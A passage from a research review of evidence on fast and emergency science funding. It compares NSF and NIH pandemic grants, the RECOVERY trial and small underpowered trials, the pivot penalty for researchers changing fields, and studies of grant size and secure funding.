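They also describe two other ways to decide quickly. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) offered up to €50,000 for urgent data collection, first come, first served. It published the call on a Friday and had enough applications by Tuesday to use up the €1.5 million budget. This approach mostly rewards people who write quickly. Japan's J-RAPID programme, which predates the pandemic, awards up to €500,000 within weeks and still uses outside peer review. This is possible because Japanese researchers accept that colleagues will drop other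 work to review emergency proposals.

### NSF's grants without outside reviewers

The US Congress lets NSF make certain grants without external peer review, including the RAPID grants described earlier and EAGER grants, which fund early exploration of untested but potentially important ideas. RAPID applicants write at most five pages explaining why the work can't wait. A programme officer, often a scientist with research experience, reads the proposal and recommends a decision, and rarely asks outside experts for advice. EAGER grants had a limit of $300,000 in 2020, and money from both programmes usually arrived in less than a month.

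*How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023), from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), argues for giving NIH the same freedom as NSF. It compares how many pandemic grants the two agencies made each month, identifying them by pandemic terms in their titles or descriptions. NSF's pandemic grants peaked in May 2020, a month after its call for proposals. NIH had been accepting proposals since February, but its grants peaked in September. NSF made more than 800 pandemic grants that year, worth $140 million, nearly all through RAPID and EAGER.

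NSF had almost no recent record of pandemic research, but it paid hundreds of teams within weeks by letting its own staff decide which projects to fund. The comparison doesn't show that outside review caused NIH's delay, though. NIH's spending peaks every September, near the end of the US government's financial year, and it largely followed that pattern in 2020. NIH also had far more money to distribute, and spent about ten times as much on the pandemic as NSF did.

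NIH's RADx-Tech programme, which helped companies develop and manufacture COVID-19 tests, suggests that outside review can be quick. It used external reviewers and took an average of 35 days to fund a successful application. The reviewers, many of them from industry, worked 40-hour weeks for little or no pay and helped applicants fill gaps in their proposals. Like the evidence on distributed peer review, this suggests that the usual delay comes largely from scheduling, and a funder might avoid it by paying reviewers to set aside a week.

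Evidence on how well NSF chooses projects is limited. IFP lists successes such as the Johns Hopkins dashboard of COVID-19 cases and an early diagnostic test, but concedes that these examples don't settle the question. It doesn't count failures or compare RAPID projects with projects that had passed outside review. Officials at NSF and at funders in France, Canada and the Netherlands told Kolarz and colleagues that skipping peer review had not led them to support poor science. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the officials were relying on their own monitoring of their own grants.

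### What NIH's 14,654 papers were about

Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues, mostly at the University of Virginia, analysed the output of NIH's emergency money. Their 2024 paper, *Machine Learning-based Analysis of Publications Funded by the National Institutes of Health*, covers 2,401 grants from 2020 and 2021 and all 14,654 papers linked to them. They used two NIH databases to pick out papers about COVID-19 and a machine-learning program to sort these by topic. Only 2,764 papers, or 19 per cent, were directly about the disease.

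The 19 per cent is a share of papers, not of money or effort, so it does not show that four fifths of the emergency money went on something else. The total includes papers on related subjects, such as general virology and vaccine distribution, and papers from research groups in which only some members had COVID-19 funding. The grants averaged six papers each within about two years, although a typical NIH grant takes 15 months to produce its first, so many of these papers must have come from work that was already under way. This is probably because NIH added emergency money to existing projects, whose other papers were then counted.

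The number of COVID-19 papers per grant, about 1.2, is more useful. The founders of Fast Grants counted about 1.4 per grant, for awards that were probably much smaller on average. But the two programmes funded different things, so the higher figure doesn't show that small grants work better. The most cited paper on the NIH list reports the main trial of Moderna's vaccine, a huge project that produced few papers but was worth more than hundreds of ordinary ones. The two programmes' lists also overlap, since a paper mapping how the virus's proteins attach to human ones is among the ten most cited on the NIH list and is presented by Fast Grants as one of its own highlights.

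Those ten papers collected about 14 per cent of the 252,029 citations. Chandrabhatla and colleagues had no comparison group of COVID-19 papers without NIH money, so they could describe what the agency's researchers studied but could not measure what the emergency funding added.

### One decisive trial and hundreds of weak ones

IFP argues that funders in a crisis should worry less about quality control and take "more shots on goal", because their best projects matter far more than their average ones. That is a good argument when a failed project wastes only its own grant, but a weak clinical trial also takes patients who could have joined a better one.

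The best project of the pandemic's early months was probably RECOVERY, a British trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to one of several treatments or to usual care. UKRI and the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), which funds research in the health service, gave it £2.1 million in March 2020 through a rapid-response call opened in February. One of its leaders, Peter Horby, had been in daily contact with doctors in Wuhan since 2 January and had helped design the first trials there, according to a case study from REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research.

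In June 2020 RECOVERY showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. The trial also showed no benefit from several other treatments, including hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that US hospitals had given to almost half of their COVID-19 patients in March. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* (Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues, 2024), a review commissioned by the World Health Organization, reports that the share of patients on oxygen who received steroids rose from 25–30 per cent to about 70 per cent across 49 countries.

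The review cites an estimate that dexamethasone saved 650,000 lives worldwide in the second half of 2020, with a plausible range from 130,000 to 1.4 million. Britain's health service put the figure at about a million by March 2021, and Kolarz and colleagues divide the original grant by that number to get a cost of £2.10 per life. This calculation leaves out the hospitals, staff and research networks that the state had already paid for, and assumes that nobody else would have made the discovery. The evaluators say that a similar trial might have happened anyway, perhaps more slowly, in which case RECOVERY's contribution would be the lives saved in the meantime, which could still be a very large number.

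Most other trials were far smaller. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* counted 689 planned, running or finished trials by 9 April 2020, with a median target of 120 participants. Hydroxychloroquine alone accounted for 110 of them. By early July only 35 trials had finished, with 3,071 participants in total.

A trial of 120 people is usually too small to show whether a drug reduces deaths. If 20 per cent of patients die under usual care and a drug cuts this by a quarter, to 15 per cent, the expected number of deaths in two groups of 60 is 12 without the drug and 9 with it. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small, and the trial would detect the benefit only about one time in nine. A trial needs 906 patients in each group to detect it four times in five, according to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical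 trial registrations*.

Janet Woodcock, who led the search for treatments in the US government's Operation Warp Speed, made the best-known estimate of the waste. She judged that only 5 per cent of the more than 400 trials under way worldwide were randomised and large enough to give a clear answer (PharmTech, 2021). She also published an analysis of the trials with Kevin Bugin in 2021. Weak trials could also produce misleading results. Glasziou and colleagues summarise a study of 91 randomised trials in which those with a higher risk of bias were more likely to report a significant effect.

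These failures show what can happen when many teams respond to an emergency separately. We can't judge fast grants by them, because companies, hospitals and universities paid for many of the trials, and nobody has sorted the trials by how quickly they were funded.

### Whether coordination or speed made the difference

RECOVERY and the small trials all started quickly, so speed can't explain why one succeeded and so many others failed. The clearest evidence that coordination mattered comes from Sacks and North (2021), who examined 200 randomised treatment trials in the United States. For the common types of treatment, late-stage trials had less than a 25 per cent chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths. If the trials of each type had formed a single trial with the same total number of patients, the chance would have been above 98 per cent. The calculation assumes that the hospitals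 would have agreed on doses and measurements and still recruited as many people, which is optimistic. But the gap is wide enough that even a much less successful merger would have helped.

Researchers can combine small trials afterwards only if the trials finish, publish their results and measure similar things. By February 2022, only 17 per cent of the more than 8,000 COVID-19 trials in one large register had reported results.

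Coordination also made research faster. RECOVERY enrolled about 15 per cent of Britain's hospital patients with COVID-19, an unusually high share. An analysis that Glasziou and colleagues cite estimates that if the trial had enrolled 50 per cent, it could have reported its early results in mid-April instead of mid-June, saving another 2,880 lives in Britain alone. Cutting a funder's decision time from three weeks to two days would have saved less than three weeks. After the first few weeks, the number of hospitals taking part mattered more than the speed of the grant decision.

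That kind of coordination is hard to set up quickly. Britain had a national health service, research staff in its hospitals and a consortium that had prepared for outbreaks for years. Just under half of the project leaders Kolarz and colleagues interviewed named existing relationships as the main reason their work had succeeded. RECOVERY started with £2.1 million, about the same as fifteen average Fast Grants, but a new funder with that sum and no such network could not have funded the same trial.

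Coordination is less important when one team can answer a question alone. A €50,000 survey in Vienna was useful without joining a larger study, and laboratories that each test a different idea can also work separately. In economics, some overlap even helped. Several researchers told the British evaluators that officials probably trusted findings more when separate teams had reached them by different methods. But ten hospitals that each try the same drug on 100 patients would do better to pool their patients, even if agreeing on a protocol takes a few extra weeks.

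## Studies of researchers moving into a new field under pressure

A field that is new or suddenly urgent has few specialists, so most of the people who could work on it are working on something else. A funder who wants them to switch needs to know how much money that takes and how good their work will be afterwards. The best studies of these questions use large collections of papers, patents and ordinary grants, so they provide only indirect evidence about fast grants.

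### The pivot penalty

Research tends to have less impact the further its authors move from their earlier work. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) named this drop the "pivot penalty" and measured it in about 26 million papers published since 1970 and about 1.7 million US patents.

Hill and colleagues measured the distance of a move by comparing the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that its author had cited in earlier papers. They calculated each journal's share of the references in the new paper and in the earlier papers, then took the cosine similarity of the two sets of shares. The similarity is 1 when the shares match and 0 when no journal appears in both sets. The size of the pivot is 1 minus this similarity. Suppose a biologist's earlier papers drew half their references from journal A and half from journal B. If the next paper cites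 only journal B, the similarity is about 0.71 and the pivot is 0.29. If it cites only journal C, the pivot is 1. For patents, they used technology classes instead of journals.

A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots became hits 7.4 per cent of the time, and those with the largest 2.2 per cent. Patents showed a penalty too, and the penalty has grown over the past five decades.

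The penalty also appeared when Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because weaker researchers change fields more often. They also studied researchers who had built on a paper that a journal later retracted. The retraction pushed these researchers to look for other topics. They moved further than similar colleagues, and the impact of their work fell. This makes it more likely that moving itself lowers impact, although losing a foundation for their work could also have lowered it.

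The content of the papers is a better explanation. Highly cited papers usually combine a few unusual ideas with many familiar ones. Papers from large pivots had plenty of unusual combinations but fewer familiar ones, as one would expect from people who don't yet know the field well. Preprints from large pivots were also less likely to be published in a journal.

The penalty remained substantial for papers with and without grant support, for large and small teams, and for researchers who worked with new co-authors. This is discouraging for a funder, but it doesn't show that money can't help, because the grants weren't assigned at random and few were designed to give a newcomer time to learn.

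An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the benefits of pivoting needed more attention. The reviewer also suggested other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. The last objection has some force, because someone who cites mainly general journals such as *Nature* and *Science* could change subject completely and appear to have hardly moved.

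Personal connections may reduce the penalty for entering a new field without solving the problems that come later. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a study of admissions to doctoral programmes, found that applicants from another discipline were at a disadvantage even before they had much of a reputation to lose. The penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline. The authors call this evidence suggestive, and stronger applicants may find better-connected referees. Among those who enrolled, students who had switched disciplines were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

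Established researchers who change fields need similar help. Physics Today's *the promises and perils of a mid career pivot* names a mentor in the new field and money to branch out as two keys to a successful switch. The Simons Foundation began a fellowship for such moves in 2022. A funder could provide mentoring cheaply by introducing each grantee who is new to the field to a specialist.

Nearly all the papers in the pivot study predate capable AI assistants, which could make an unfamiliar field easier to learn. But FQxI's *Risky Business* describes an early study of 41 million papers, in which James Evans and colleagues found that AI use favoured established fields over new ideas, though researchers using AI published over three times as many papers as others. The study covers what researchers chose to do with AI, which may differ from what they could do if a funder paid them to switch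 fields.

### Scientists who turned to COVID-19

The pandemic drew an unprecedented number of researchers into a new subject. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* found that about 720,000 people had published on COVID-19 by August 2021, and that they came from all 174 scientific subfields in its analysis. Its authors worried that many of these people lacked the right background and that such hasty work would often be unreliable.

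Emergency grants can explain only part of this movement, since many researchers began studying the virus with money they already had. Curiosity, closed laboratories and the wish to help probably mattered too. When a subject becomes important enough, some researchers will move into it without a new grant, so a funder risks paying them for work they would have done anyway.

Hill and colleagues found that researchers who wrote about COVID-19 had moved unusually far from their earlier work. On average, their COVID-19 papers had more impact than other papers of the time, because so many people wanted to read about the virus. Among the COVID-19 papers, however, impact fell steeply the further the researchers had moved. Someone from a remote field therefore lost much of the advantage that the new attention could give a virologist who had switched from another coronavirus.

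The pandemic is a useful test because researchers didn't choose when it began, so their moves are less likely to reflect careers that were already going badly. But researchers still chose whether to study it and how far to move from their old field, and those who moved furthest may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Haste can also lower quality among people who stay in their own field. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biology, where researchers compete to publish the shape of a protein first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so scientists rush them and do worse work. A funder who announces that a question is urgent may encourage the same behaviour. Some of the weak research on COVID-19 probably came from this kind of racing and would have appeared even if only specialists had taken part.

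### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the Harvard economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change research topics. He used NIH's requests for applications, which set aside money for a chosen topic. Scientists can ignore these requests and propose work on almost any biomedical subject in NIH's open competitions, so their decisions about which requests to answer show how much they value staying close to their own work.

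Myers measured that closeness with the text-matching method that PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, uses to find related articles. The method gives a high score to two documents that share many rare subject terms. Myers scored the calls against the earlier papers of about 140,000 potential applicants, which produced 20.2 million scientist-call pairs. On average, a scientist had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of applying to a given call, which works out to fewer than 80 applicants per call.

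Myers then compared how a call's budget and its closeness to a scientist's earlier work affected the decision to apply. Larger budgets attract more rivals, which makes a call less appealing, so Myers predicted the competition for each call and allowed for it. In one version of the analysis, a budget one standard deviation larger (a typical difference between calls) raised the chance of applying by about 4 in 10,000, while a topic one standard deviation closer to the scientist's earlier work raised it by about 17 in 10,000. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

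Myers concluded from such estimates that moving a scientist one standard deviation further away takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The scientist's next project could be a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, or a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses, each about one standard deviation from its neighbour. An outsider would see all three as the same field. If a step of that size is so expensive, persuading an established virologist to switch to a completely different subject would presumably cost far more.

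Expected funding is the size of an award multiplied by the chance of winning it. A scientist with a 20 per cent chance of $300,000 a year can expect $60,000. A funder could quadruple this by offering $1.2 million at the same odds, or by raising the odds to 80 per cent. Fast programmes have mostly offered small sums at poor odds. An average Fast Grant of $190,000, with a 4 per cent chance of success, had an expected value of about $7,600 to an applicant. That can justify spending half an hour on a form, but it is a weak reason to redirect a laboratory. Such a programme would probably attract mainly people who were already close to the subject or already wanted to move.

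The fourfold figure may be too high for some purposes. NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio. Scientists may have neglected those topics because they were unpromising, in which case the figure reflects the topics' lack of appeal as well as the difficulty of moving. Requests from Congress may have the opposite effect, since they tend to favour diseases with good scientific opportunities. The estimate also describes established biomedical scientists, who have much more to give up than students and recent graduates because their equipment, staff and reputations are tied to their present work.

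A small field can also recruit the scientists who are easiest to persuade, rather than the average scientist. A programme with 50 places may fill them all even if 99.9 per cent of scientists ignore its call for applications. The average cost of persuading a scientist to switch matters more to a government that wants to shift a whole discipline.

Myers's results on quality are more encouraging than the pivot study's. After controlling for differences between projects and people, Myers found that winning a targeted grant raised the standing of the journals in which scientists published by about 7 per cent, the same as winning an open grant. The extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because the scientists who apply for it are more productive. These scientists mostly moved to nearby topics and chose which calls to answer, so the result suggests that modest redirection needn't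 harm quality, but it is little guide to how people from distant fields would do.

### What happens when the grant comes up for renewal

Researchers who change direction eventually need more money, often from a funder that had no part in the move. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examines how NIH treats such researchers, using data on 103,164 funding periods of its standard project grants between 1980 and 2015. About 45 per cent of these periods were followed by a renewal.

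They measured changes of direction using the subject headings that professional indexers attach to biomedical papers. For each grant, they calculated the share of heading pairs that the investigator had not combined in the previous five years. A scientist who had studied both zebrafish and kidney disease, but never together, would count as doing something new by combining them.

The tenth of grants with the most new pairs had a renewal rate 6.9 percentage points below that of the tenth with the fewest, after adjustments for the investigator's age, record, institution and other characteristics. Compared with grants in the middle, the renewal rate was 4.1 points higher for the tenth with the fewest new pairs and 2.8 points lower for the tenth with the most, so more than half of the gap came from higher renewal among the grants that changed least.

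By contrast, grants whose papers combined subjects that hardly anyone had combined before were more likely to be renewed. Reviewers therefore seem to welcome new ideas but to be less keen on investigators who leave their own area of research. The penalty for changing direction was about as large when the original proposal had announced the change and NIH had agreed to fund it. Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that new investigators faced a larger penalty for risk-taking in general.

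Reviewers may have good reasons for this. Grants that changed direction more led to fewer papers in the next period, which fits the idea that switching takes time. But among renewed grants, those that had changed direction more produced papers that received more citations in patents. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this as a sign that NIH sets the bar too high for risky work. The pattern could also arise because a high bar lets through only the best of the grants that changed direction, even if the rejected ones deserved rejection. Telling these explanations apart would require data on projects that narrowly won or lost renewal.

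The study's data also included only grants that NIH had already funded at least once, and didn't distinguish failed applications from decisions not to apply. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who funds a career change with a one-year grant. A recipient who must return to ordinary funders afterwards is safest keeping the old research going on the side, or going back to it.

### The wartime research office

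The US Office of Scientific Research and Development is the best example of a government moving scientists quickly into new fields. The engineer Vannevar Bush led it from 1941, and it absorbed the wartime committee that had authorised projects within a week. The Office asked the armed forces what they needed, chose universities and companies to do the work, and paid them under contract. It made more than 2,200 contracts worth over $536 million in total, an average of about $240,000 each (more than $4 million in today's money).

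Much of the early staff of the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed radar, were nuclear physicists who had to learn a new subject. They worked full time alongside engineers, and Britain had already supplied a key component, a powerful source of short radio waves. Their success shows that a big change of direction can work when newcomers have a clear task, strong colleagues and enough money to drop everything else. This is only one case, though, and people remember radar better than the projects that failed.

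The Office also ran a medical programme, which helped bring penicillin into mass production and supported work on blood substitutes and malaria treatments. It paid for clinical trials and manufacturing as well as laboratory research, so a promising result didn't have to wait for another funder.

Ginexi explains in *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?* that contracts gave the government control over the direction of research. Under a grant, researchers propose a question and keep a good deal of freedom. NIH switched to grants at the end of the war, when its staff wrote to the dean of every medical school to invite applications. Within a year they had awarded 264 grants totaling $3.9 million, or about $15,000 each. These were much closer to today's small grants than the wartime contracts had been.

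Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, traced what happened to the places and technologies that had received wartime research money. Local clusters of invention grew up around them, along with new high-tech companies and jobs, and these effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention also shifted permanently towards the technologies that the Office had funded. Gross and Sampat attribute the persistence mainly to self-reinforcing growth, as companies and skilled workers gathered where others already were.

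The Office picked strong institutions and promising technologies, some of which would have grown anyway. The armed forces also kept spending on electronics and aircraft during the Cold War, often in the same places. This makes it hard to separate the effect of five years of emergency research from that of the decades of spending that followed. The evidence for a lasting change in direction is good, but the first round of funding may not have caused all of it.

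The wartime contracts were fast, but they were often large, and a central staff decided what they were for, so they are poor evidence for small grants to individuals who choose their own questions. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat ask where else this way of organising research applies, and note that people often cite the Manhattan Project when they mean the broader effort. Few research fields have a customer like the Office's, the armed forces, which could explain their problems and put a working device to use within months.

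Central direction also depends on picking the right targets, because a strongly directed programme can move many people to the wrong question as efficiently as to the right one. Coburn writes in *Why researchers change direction* that targeting in biomedicine has mostly meant choosing diseases, and that some diseases receive more money than others relative to the harm they cause.

### Whether a less-cited paper is worth less

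The pivot penalty measures the attention that papers receive compared with others in the same field and year. A funder cares about the value of the answers, which also depends on how important the question is. If the new question is important enough, a researcher can do more good by switching to it, even if their work there is less successful.

In the pivot study, a hundred papers with the smallest pivots include 7.4 hits on average, and a hundred with the largest include 2.2. As a rough estimate, if hits are all that count, moving is worthwhile when a hit on the new question is worth more than about 3.4 times a hit on the old one. If it is worth ten times as much, a hundred papers are worth 7.4 old-field hits if the researcher stays and 22 if they move.

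These figures are for the largest moves, and the penalty for moving to a nearby field is smaller. The calculation also leaves out the time spent learning and any extra money needed to persuade the researcher to move, both of which make a move harder to justify.

It also assumes that an unsuccessful paper does no harm. This is often false in medicine, where a weak trial uses up patients and a misleading result can change how doctors treat people. An unsuccessful theoretical or computational paper usually does less damage, but specialists still have to spend time finding the errors, and in a small field their time may be the scarcest resource.

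The value of newcomers also depends on who else would do the work. A funder should normally support experienced people in the field first if they lack money. But if they are all fully funded, the alternative to a newcomer's paper may be no paper, in which case it matters little that a specialist would have written a better one.

Finally, the penalty applies to individual papers, and a researcher who moves may stay in the new field for the rest of their career. Someone who writes two poor papers while learning a field and then does good work in it for ten years may be an excellent investment. But a funder who needs an answer within two years may get only those first papers.

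## Comparisons of small grants with large ones

A funder with a fixed budget can give many researchers a little money or a few researchers a lot. There is much more data on this choice than on fast grants, because many agencies publish the size of their awards. But most of the grants studied went through ordinary, slow review, so the results are mainly about size, not speed.

### Diminishing returns to grant size

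Many small grants produce more in total than a few large ones if each extra dollar for the same researcher achieves less than the one before. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) uses the formula I = aF^b, where I is a researcher's impact, F is the researcher's funding, and a and b are estimated from data. Returns diminish if b is less than 1. If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles its results, so the size of grants doesn't affect the total.

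Suppose b is 0.5 and a $100,000 grant leads to 4 papers. A $400,000 grant then leads to 8 papers, since quadrupling the money multiplies output by the square root of four. Four separate $100,000 grants lead to 16 papers in total.

Fortin and Currie estimated b for 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology, using four years of grants from the national science funder, NSERC. The estimates for number of papers were about 0.4 in the two biological fields and 0.84 in chemistry. The estimates for total citations were about 0.75 in the biological fields and 1.14 in chemistry, but none of these differed reliably from 1. The evidence for diminishing returns is good for the number of papers in biology but weak for total citations.

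They then used their estimates to compare one researcher on a double-sized grant with two on average grants. The pair would produce 20 per cent more highly cited papers, and the single researcher's best paper would have 14 per cent fewer citations than the pair's best. This is partly because funding two people gives the funder two chances of a success. Funding explained at most 28 per cent of the variation in impact, so a funder can't predict impact well from the size of a grant.

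Simple comparisons of this kind can mislead because large grants tend to go to people who are already successful. Suppose that on $100,000 each, researcher A would publish 10 papers and researcher B would publish 5. The funder gives A $200,000 and B $100,000, and A publishes 12 papers. Comparing A with B suggests that doubling the money more than doubles output, but the extra $100,000 bought only two papers. This bias makes large grants look better than they are, so if returns still appear to diminish, the case for small grants is stronger. Fortin and Currie also compared the same researchers over time, which largely avoids the problem. Those whose NSERC funding rose did not, on average, have more impact afterwards.

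Money from other sources could bias the results the other way. If every researcher also has $100,000 from elsewhere, doubling a $25,000 NSERC grant raises their total funding by only 20 per cent, so the extra money would seem to have little effect even if it were used very well. However, researchers who also held grants from Canada's health research agency, which were typically much larger, had no more impact than those who did not, which makes this bias less of a concern.

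Most other studies had similar results. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed the literature and found 19 studies of grant size and performance. In 17 of them, larger grants brought worse results, no clear benefit, or benefits that levelled off or shrank above some size. The other two found that more money was associated with more output, but did not test whether the gains tapered off. One of the more careful studies matched holders of well-funded South African research chairs with similar researchers who had no chair, and found that each additional paper from the chairs cost 22 times as much. Another found that smaller grants from the 2009 US stimulus produced about as many citations per dollar as ordinary NIH grants.

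These results count against very large grants but don't show that the smallest grants are best. At one NIH institute, output rose only modestly once a laboratory had more than about $250,000 to $300,000 a year, and it fell above $750,000. At another, returns to basic research began to diminish only above about $4.5 million per grant. Most fast programmes offer well below these amounts. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can also be too small. They note that most of the studies come from North America, focus on biomedicine and measure success by papers and citations.

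A grant may be too small to support a productive team or buy essential equipment. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær, 2016) reports that research groups seem to need about five to eight members, and that there is no conclusive evidence that growing further helps. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) gives the example of telescopes and particle accelerators, which a funder can't replace with a hundred small projects.

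### When researchers differ greatly in ability

A stronger argument for concentrating money is that some researchers may be far more productive than others. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimated these differences by surveying US professors on how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The method assumes that people who expect to achieve more with a resource will pay more for it. The median professor would pay 10 cents for a dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

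Bertolotti and colleagues combined the researchers' answers with a model in which researchers divide their time between research, raising money and leisure. They estimated that within a broad field, a researcher at the 90th percentile is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. In narrower fields, after allowing for other differences, the ratio was about 29. The model suggests that moving money and time to the people who would use them best could raise total scientific output by about 160 per cent. They treat these figures as plausible upper limits, because the figures come from researchers' beliefs about themselves and from hypothetical choices.

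Even a much smaller difference can reverse the case for small grants. In the example with $400,000, suppose that one of the four researchers is five times as productive as the others. Four equal grants lead to 32 papers, 20 from the best researcher and 4 from each of the rest. Giving all the money to the best researcher leads to 40, but if the funder picks one of the others, it leads to only 8. Concentrating the money therefore produces more papers on average only if the funder picks correctly more than three times in four. So a funder who is unsure which applicants are exceptional has a good reason to make several smaller grants.

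### Exploratory grants chosen by NSF staff

From 1990 to 2006, NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research programme, the forerunner of its RAPID and EAGER grants, made 4,972 awards averaging about $54,000. As with RAPID grants, NSF's programme officers chose the projects without outside reviewers, usually after discussing the idea with the researcher and reading a proposal of a few pages. If a full proposal had failed, an officer could suggest that the researcher submit its most promising part. Discussions with officers discouraged unsuitable applications, and 76 per cent of proposals succeeded in 2005, more than three times the rate for proposals that went to reviewers.

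NSF hired the research company SRI International to evaluate the programme. Wagner and Alexander, who led the evaluation, conclude in *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (2013) that more than 10 per cent of the projects had transformative results. They compare this with the figure of about 3 per cent that the US National Academies suggested for research in general. A Federation of American Scientists memo quotes the 10 per cent figure and calls the programme "wildly effective".

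That judgement is too generous. It relied on a survey of the grantees, interviews with NSF staff and citation counts, and both the grantees and the staff had reasons to think well of the projects. Wagner and Alexander describe the successes as "creating whole new fields of scientific inquiry", which would mean the programme started nearly 500 new fields. They had no control group, so we don't know how many ordinary NSF projects would have passed the same test. An evaluator could find out by asking experts to rate a mixture of exploratory and ordinary projects without telling them which were which.

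The individual cases are more convincing. One grant in the 1990s supported work on passing genetic material through a tiny hole in a membrane, an idea for reading DNA that nobody had yet proposed in a refereed journal. The researchers detected DNA and RNA this way and measured the length of the molecules, and the method became an active field of research. Several other successes came from mid-career scientists trying something new. For example, a specialist in bee behaviour began studying genes, and two researchers who studied how people respond to threats began running experiments in virtual reality. They were applying new tools to questions they already studied, which was probably much easier than entering a distant field.

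The grants also helped people win larger ones. About two thirds of the grantees who answered the survey had used their results in a full proposal or planned to, and 73 per cent of those known to have submitted one had already won funding. That is around three times NSF's usual success rate, though programme officers had picked these researchers as promising. But the grants were too short to train many students, and NSF staff spent only about 0.6 per cent of the agency's budget on the programme when they could have spent 5 per cent. Wagner and Alexander suspect that staff were still avoiding risk, since a programme for risky ideas should have more failures.

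### Long, secure funding from Howard Hughes

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private US organisation, does almost the opposite. It appoints a small number of biomedical scientists, typically for five years, and lets them change projects freely. It usually renews their appointments at least once. The first review is lenient, and scientists who fail a review receive two more years of funding while they look for another funder. A standard NIH grant pays for a specific project and typically lasts three to five years.

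*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who depended mainly on NIH funding. Because the HHMI scientists already had better records, the study estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, type of laboratory and other characteristics. It excluded 4 HHMI scientists whose records were too strong to match and 45 prizewinners who had very little chance of appointment. It then gave more weight to the remaining prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists.

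The study compared how each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes the effect of any fixed difference in ability. HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39 per cent, the number of papers among the most cited 5 per cent in the life sciences by 55 per cent, and the number among the top 1 per cent by 97 per cent. The appointees also changed topics more, with about 10 per cent less overlap between their earlier and later subjects.

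The appointees also had more failures, publishing about 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after allowing for the papers' age. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that secure funding encouraged risk-taking, because if the committee had merely picked rising stars, they should have had fewer failures. But the appointees published more papers of every kind, so the share that failed probably changed little. The near doubling of top papers is better evidence that their research had changed.

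HHMI scientists also had generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. This makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from security and how much from money. The selection panel may also have spotted signs of promise that the matching missed. The two groups performed similarly for about three years after the appointments, and HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five, so a funder who needed results within two years would have seen no benefit.

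### What happens when the money stops

In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) used spending records from 31 US universities to make month-by-month comparisons between laboratories whose main NIH grant was renewed more than 30 days late and laboratories whose grants were renewed on time. Just over a fifth of the renewals in the sample were that late.

Laboratories with only one major NIH grant cut their spending by 52 per cent over the 16 months around the grant's expiry, and by 96 per cent in the worst month. They took about nine months after expiry to catch up. Laboratories with several such grants kept their spending steady. The data leave out universities' own money, which probably covered some of the gap. Tham found no clear effect on publications, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

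IRIS, the institute that supplies the university records, summarises a follow-up study of laboratory staff whose funding was interrupted. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20 per cent less than colleagues whose funding had continued. Trainees and other staff below faculty level lost the most.

Such funding gaps can occur more often with short grants, but a fast grant is also a good way to fill one. The median laboratory with a single major grant spent about $17,100 a month from its NIH grants, so roughly $50,000 would cover three months of that spending. The same sum might help a laboratory that already has several grants much less.

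### How grant size affects researchers' plans

Large and small grants may also lead people to do different kinds of research. Myers and Tham (2023) tested this in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* by offering 4,175 US professors an imaginary grant. They randomly varied its value from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years and asked each professor to choose the two most important changes it would allow.

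Professors who imagined receiving smaller grants were more likely to choose work in new directions, while those who imagined larger ones were more likely to expand existing projects. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but not untenured ones, perhaps because a long grant does little to protect someone whose job is insecure. Both larger and longer grants made professors give speed a lower priority.

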